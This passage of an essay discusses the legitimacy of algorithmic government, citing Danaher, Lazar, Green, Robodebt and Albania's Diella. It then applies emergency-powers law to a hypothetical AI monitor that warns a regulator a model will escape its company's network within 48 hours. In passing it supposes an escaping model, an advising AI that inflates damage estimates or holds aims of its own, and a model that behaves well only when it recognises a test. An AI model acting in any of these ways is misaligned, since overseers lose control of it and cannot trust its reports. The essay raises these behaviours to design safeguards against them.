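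Danaher fears that the same could happen to government through many small, sensible steps. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. He models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts, who may know more than everyone else but whose reasons others can't assess.

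He concedes that algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and that a carefully built one might be less biased than an official, so he doesn't want people simply to resist them. But he doubts that human review solves the problem. If nobody can interpret the system, reviewers can't judge it, and if only specialists can interpret it, everyone else has to trust the specialists, which is Estlund's problem again.

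Danaher also considers giving each citizen a private AI assistant to explain the government's algorithms. Chatbots have since made that idea ordinary, but his objections still apply, since people would depend on whoever built the assistant. He also notes that top-ranked players could be a handicap in teams of humans and chess computers because they second-guessed the machine too readily. Citizens might likewise get the best answers by deferring to their assistants, but then they wouldn't be participating in the way he intended.

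*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity damages legitimacy only through the breaches of rights and duties that follow from it, as when a woman can't appeal the loss of a benefit because she can't learn why she lost it. If that is correct, a government could legitimately use an opaque tool so long as it protected those rights in some other way. The paper also suggests that algorithms don't have such duties, so the standards for human rulers may not fit them. But a regulator who acts on an algorithm's advice would still be bound by her own duties.

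### What American law allows

In *Regulating by Robot*, the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2017) concluded that American agencies could, if they did so responsibly, use machine learning to make rules and decide cases under existing law, including the limits on delegating power, the right to due process and the ban on discrimination. In a companion essay, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, they say that government uses of AI "fit well within existing legal frameworks".

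Congress may give power to an agency if it also supplies a principle for the agency to follow. An algorithm that pursues a precisely specified goal is arguably more constrained than an official with broad discretion. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese 2021) suggests that the mathematical properties of algorithms could even make them more faithful agents of democratic institutions than people are. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai) adds that human judgement in public administration is prone to well-documented errors and biases, some of which have led to tragedies. Algorithms should therefore be compared with real officials rather than ideal ones.

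This case fits the algorithms of 2017 better than it fits a language model that recommends halting a training run. Someone who builds a tool to predict tax evasion can say exactly what it should predict and count how often it is right. Nobody has written a formula for when a training run is too dangerous, so it is harder to say what goal the model is following.

Legal permission also depends on agencies following the law. An article republished by The Living Library argues that the gap between the promise of due process and what agencies do is widening, and that agencies are rushing to automate before anyone has closed it. Coglianese and Lehr would presumably answer that their conclusion covers only responsible use. In their own summary, they also urge agencies to keep ways for officials to deal empathically with the public.

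### The duty to explain

Lazar argues that power can't be legitimate if the people who authorise it can't tell whether its holders are using it properly. He imagines a town that lets a computer choose 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up a wrapper. Even if the computer did choose the stranger, he can't prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

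On Lazar's view, officials owe an explanation to the whole political community, not only to the person affected. The explanation doesn't have to be technical, but citizens need to know which rule an official applied, what evidence she used, whether she treats similar cases alike and who gave her the power. She can often explain this without knowing how the model works internally. Lazar's test is therefore easier to pass than Danaher's, which requires that people can scrutinise the factors behind a system's output.

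Critics reply that when the stakes are high, accuracy matters more than explanation. Patients would rather have a drug that works than one their doctors can explain. Lazar accepts this for medicine, where trials can show that a drug works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. The case for relying on an AI that recommends halting a training run is much weaker. Nobody can run a randomised trial to test whether such halts prevent catastrophes, and the company that built the AI may have its own interest in what it recommends.

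A full public explanation might also reveal a security flaw. Lazar proposes explaining the decision to elected representatives in a secure setting, as armed forces should do with secret operations. This keeps the flaw secret, but most citizens must then rely on a committee.

### Human review that doesn't work

Governments usually promise that a person will check what the algorithm recommends. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents that make some version of this promise. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

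Green found that the evidence mostly contradicts the assumption behind all three. A police officer can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by approving whatever the system says. Where officials do use their judgement, they often use it badly. Police in London thought that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Automation bias explains the London officers' error but not that of the judges, who rejected the algorithms' recommendations and made things worse.

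Green thinks such policies can do active harm, because they make a faulty tool look safe and let its vendor blame the official who used it.

However, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Many of the studies also concern quick, repeated judgements about individuals. An official who faces one momentous decision may take more care, though she will have had much less practice.

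Green proposes that government agencies justify their use of algorithms in advance, rather than drop human review and trust the machine. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits a decision and give evidence that any human review improves the outcome. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification, so most of the scrutiny would happen when nobody is in a hurry.

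### Three governments that delegated

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, went wrong using simple arithmetic. It spread a welfare recipient's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. Averaging would show him earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing, and the system would demand money back. He would then have to prove it wrong, perhaps with payslips several years old.

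Robodebt failed on results and procedure, and the government had no legal right to raise debts this way. Government lawyers had warned about the method before the scheme began. Tribunal members later ruled against it in individual cases, but the department didn't appeal, so no court tested the method until 2019. A settlement eventually brought refunds, cancelled debts and compensation worth about A$1.8 billion. Lazar uses Robodebt to show why explanations matter, since explaining the debts revealed that the system was applying a rule it should not have applied. But the officials who ran the scheme understood the method, so a more interpretable algorithm would have made no difference.

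Legal authority and human review did not protect Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefits. The tax authority used a model to pick out claims that might be fraudulent, and it treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The model only advised, but the officials who reviewed the high-scoring claims did not know why it had chosen them. Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations or ruinous repayment demands, often for a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake. Parliament had passed the strict law behind those demands, and the highest administrative court upheld the authority's reading of it until 2019.

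In Albania, by contrast, people didn't trust the human officials. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system that had been a virtual assistant on the government's website, as a minister. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders to make them free of corruption. Opponents called the appointment unconstitutional, and a presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for Diella.

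Coglianese and Lai's comparison with real officials supports Rama's case, since a system that can't take bribes might well award contracts more fairly. But people choose the system's criteria, update it and can switch it off. A corrupt bidder who once had to bribe many procurement officers might now need to influence only the few people who run it. Responsibility has also moved to the head of government, who is harder to discipline than a procurement officer.

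### Forty-eight hours

An AI system that monitors developers' logs might recommend that an official at a national AI regulator halt a training run, because it predicts that within 48 hours the model will be able to copy itself out of the company's network. Its reasoning might run to thousands of pages, which nobody could check in time. A deadline this short is plausible, since the main attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days.

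Her staff can still confirm that the log entries exist, rerun one or two of the tests, ask the company for its account, and look up how often the system's earlier alarms were real. Suppose one in twelve was real.

The cost of a seven-day halt is mostly idle chips and lost time. If that comes to $50 million and an escaped model would do $10 billion of damage, a halt that prevents the escape is worth ordering when the chance of an escape is above 0.5%. If one alarm in twelve is real, the chance is about 8%, and twelve halts would cost $600 million to prevent $10 billion of damage. If deleting the model destroyed $5 billion of work, the chance of an escape would have to be above 50% to justify it.

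This reasoning is dangerous if the AI also estimates the damage, because it can justify anything by making the estimate large enough. If it estimated the damage at $10 trillion, a 0.05% chance would be enough to justify deleting the model. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to limit the available measures beforehand, regardless of the calculation's result.

The sums also cover only results. Whether the official has the right to order a halt depends on what the legislature has approved.

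| | Legislature approved the procedure | Legislature did not |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day halt | She may order it on advice she can't fully check, then must report and defend it | She may ask the developer to halt, or ask someone who has emergency powers to order it |
| Deleting the model | Only if the statute allows it and people have checked the evidence | She may not order it |

The top-left case is the easiest to defend. The official can say that the legislature had approved the monitoring system, that the system raised an alarm of a kind the statute names, and that she imposed the temporary measure the statute provides. That is nearly enough to meet Lazar's test, but Danaher's requires more, which only a later review could supply.

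Some theorists would let the official act without legal power in the top-right case if she does so openly and accepts the public's judgement afterwards. That might be right once. But the next official could cite her action as a precedent for acting on a weaker alarm, and the company would have good reason to disobey both of them.

If the regulator doesn't act, the company's executives decide what risk everyone else will bear. In a lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar observes that technology companies settle safety questions unilaterally and without transparency, in ways that wouldn't meet even loose standards of legitimacy. That is a good argument for giving the regulator the power to act, but it doesn't mean she already has it.

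The credibility of an AI's advice depends partly on who built it. If the company under investigation built it, a recommendation to halt is fairly credible because it goes against the company's interest, while an all-clear is much less credible. If a rival built it, the reverse is true. A publicly controlled system avoids both conflicts of interest, but it may be weaker or depend on a model that one of the companies trained. Any of these systems might also have aims of its own, which is another reason to prefer a halt that people can reverse.

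### Borrowing from emergency powers

Constitutional lawyers have long dealt with decisions that can't wait. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's *The Law of the Exception* (2004) contrasts a constitutional model of emergency powers, which descends from the Roman dictatorship, with a legislative model, in which parliaments grant special powers by statute. In Rome, a consul named the dictator, normally at the Senate's request, for no more than six months. The dictator's task was to end the threat and restore normal government.

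This separation between declaring an emergency and using the powers it unlocks is useful in the 48-hour case. A system that both detects the danger and switches off the chips fills both roles. Leaving the shutdown to an official keeps the roles separate, even if she nearly always agrees with the system's assessment.

*Regulating European emergency powers* (Fernández Arribas, 2024) shows that because the European Union has only scattered emergency provisions, its governments improvised in the financial crisis and the pandemic, using separate treaties and broad readings of existing law. Parliaments lost influence, and measures that were meant to be temporary lasted. The pandemic recovery fund was due to pay out within four years, but repaying its debts will take nearly 40. Fernández Arribas proposes settling in advance when an emergency exists, who gets which powers, who checks them, and which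 rights they may limit.

Time limits work only if the measure ends when nobody acts. In Italy, an emergency decree loses its effect retroactively unless parliament turns it into law within 60 days. In the United States, the president can renew a national emergency every year, and to end one, Congress in practice needs enough votes to override a veto. According to an article from Temple University, renewal has become routine, with little restraint from the legislature or the courts. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than 45 years.

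Italian governments abused their system too, by reissuing expired decrees until the constitutional court stopped them. Officials could abuse a halt on a training run in the same way. If an official renewed a seven-day halt 26 times, it would last half a year. If capabilities doubled every four months, the company's rivals would become nearly three times as capable in that time. A safer rule would end the halt after seven days unless a court or a legislative committee voted to extend it, and would forbid a new halt on the same evidence. Reviewers could use those days to study the AI's reasoning, publish their findings and compensate the company if the alarm was careless.

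Emergency powers suit a continuous takeoff less well than a single dangerous run. Fernández Arribas reserves them for sudden threats and excludes crises that develop gradually, but a smooth rise in capability has no obvious starting point. If serious alarms came every month, emergency powers would become the ordinary way of governing. There might also be no normal state to restore, because the models would be stronger at the end of each emergency than at its start.

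### Who holds the tool

Lazar points out that software concentrates power. Courts in many parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Previously, no individual could have influenced bail decisions across all those courts without going through legislatures or judges. Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

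If one model advised several regulators on when to halt training, the company that built it could make it slightly more lenient toward the company's own methods, or slightly stricter about a competitor's, and every regulator's position would shift at once without anyone voting on the change. The company might do this unintentionally, since a model trained on one company's safety research may treat that company's practices as normal.

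The tool could still be abused if the government controlled it. A small group in charge of the alarm, the threshold and the off switch could halt a company for displeasing the president and claim to be following the tool's recommendation. Splitting control would help. One body could run the monitor, another could order the halt, and a third could review the complete records afterwards. Each extra body adds delay, so in a 48-hour emergency perhaps only the first two could act before the deadline.

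### What advance authorisation can settle

A legislature that approves a procedure before a crisis can settle most questions about who may act and how. It can specify which official may order a halt, what kind of evidence she needs and how long the halt may last. It can also require a review, Green's written justification and publication of test results. The legislature can decide how many false alarms are acceptable, too. Engineers have no right to make that decision alone, because it affects other people's money and safety.

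It can't make a particular alarm accurate or a bad rule fair, as the Dutch parents found. It also can't replace the consent of people abroad, who would suffer from an escaped model too but have no vote on the threshold.

The approval also goes out of date. If legislators approve one named model, developers will probably have replaced it within the year, but approving any model that does the job means consenting to systems nobody has yet built. A reasonable compromise is to approve a test, such as a maximum rate of false alarms and missed dangers on cases with known answers, and let the regulator use only models that have recently passed it. But a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would also pass, and the legislature would then have authorised a system quite different from the one it intended.
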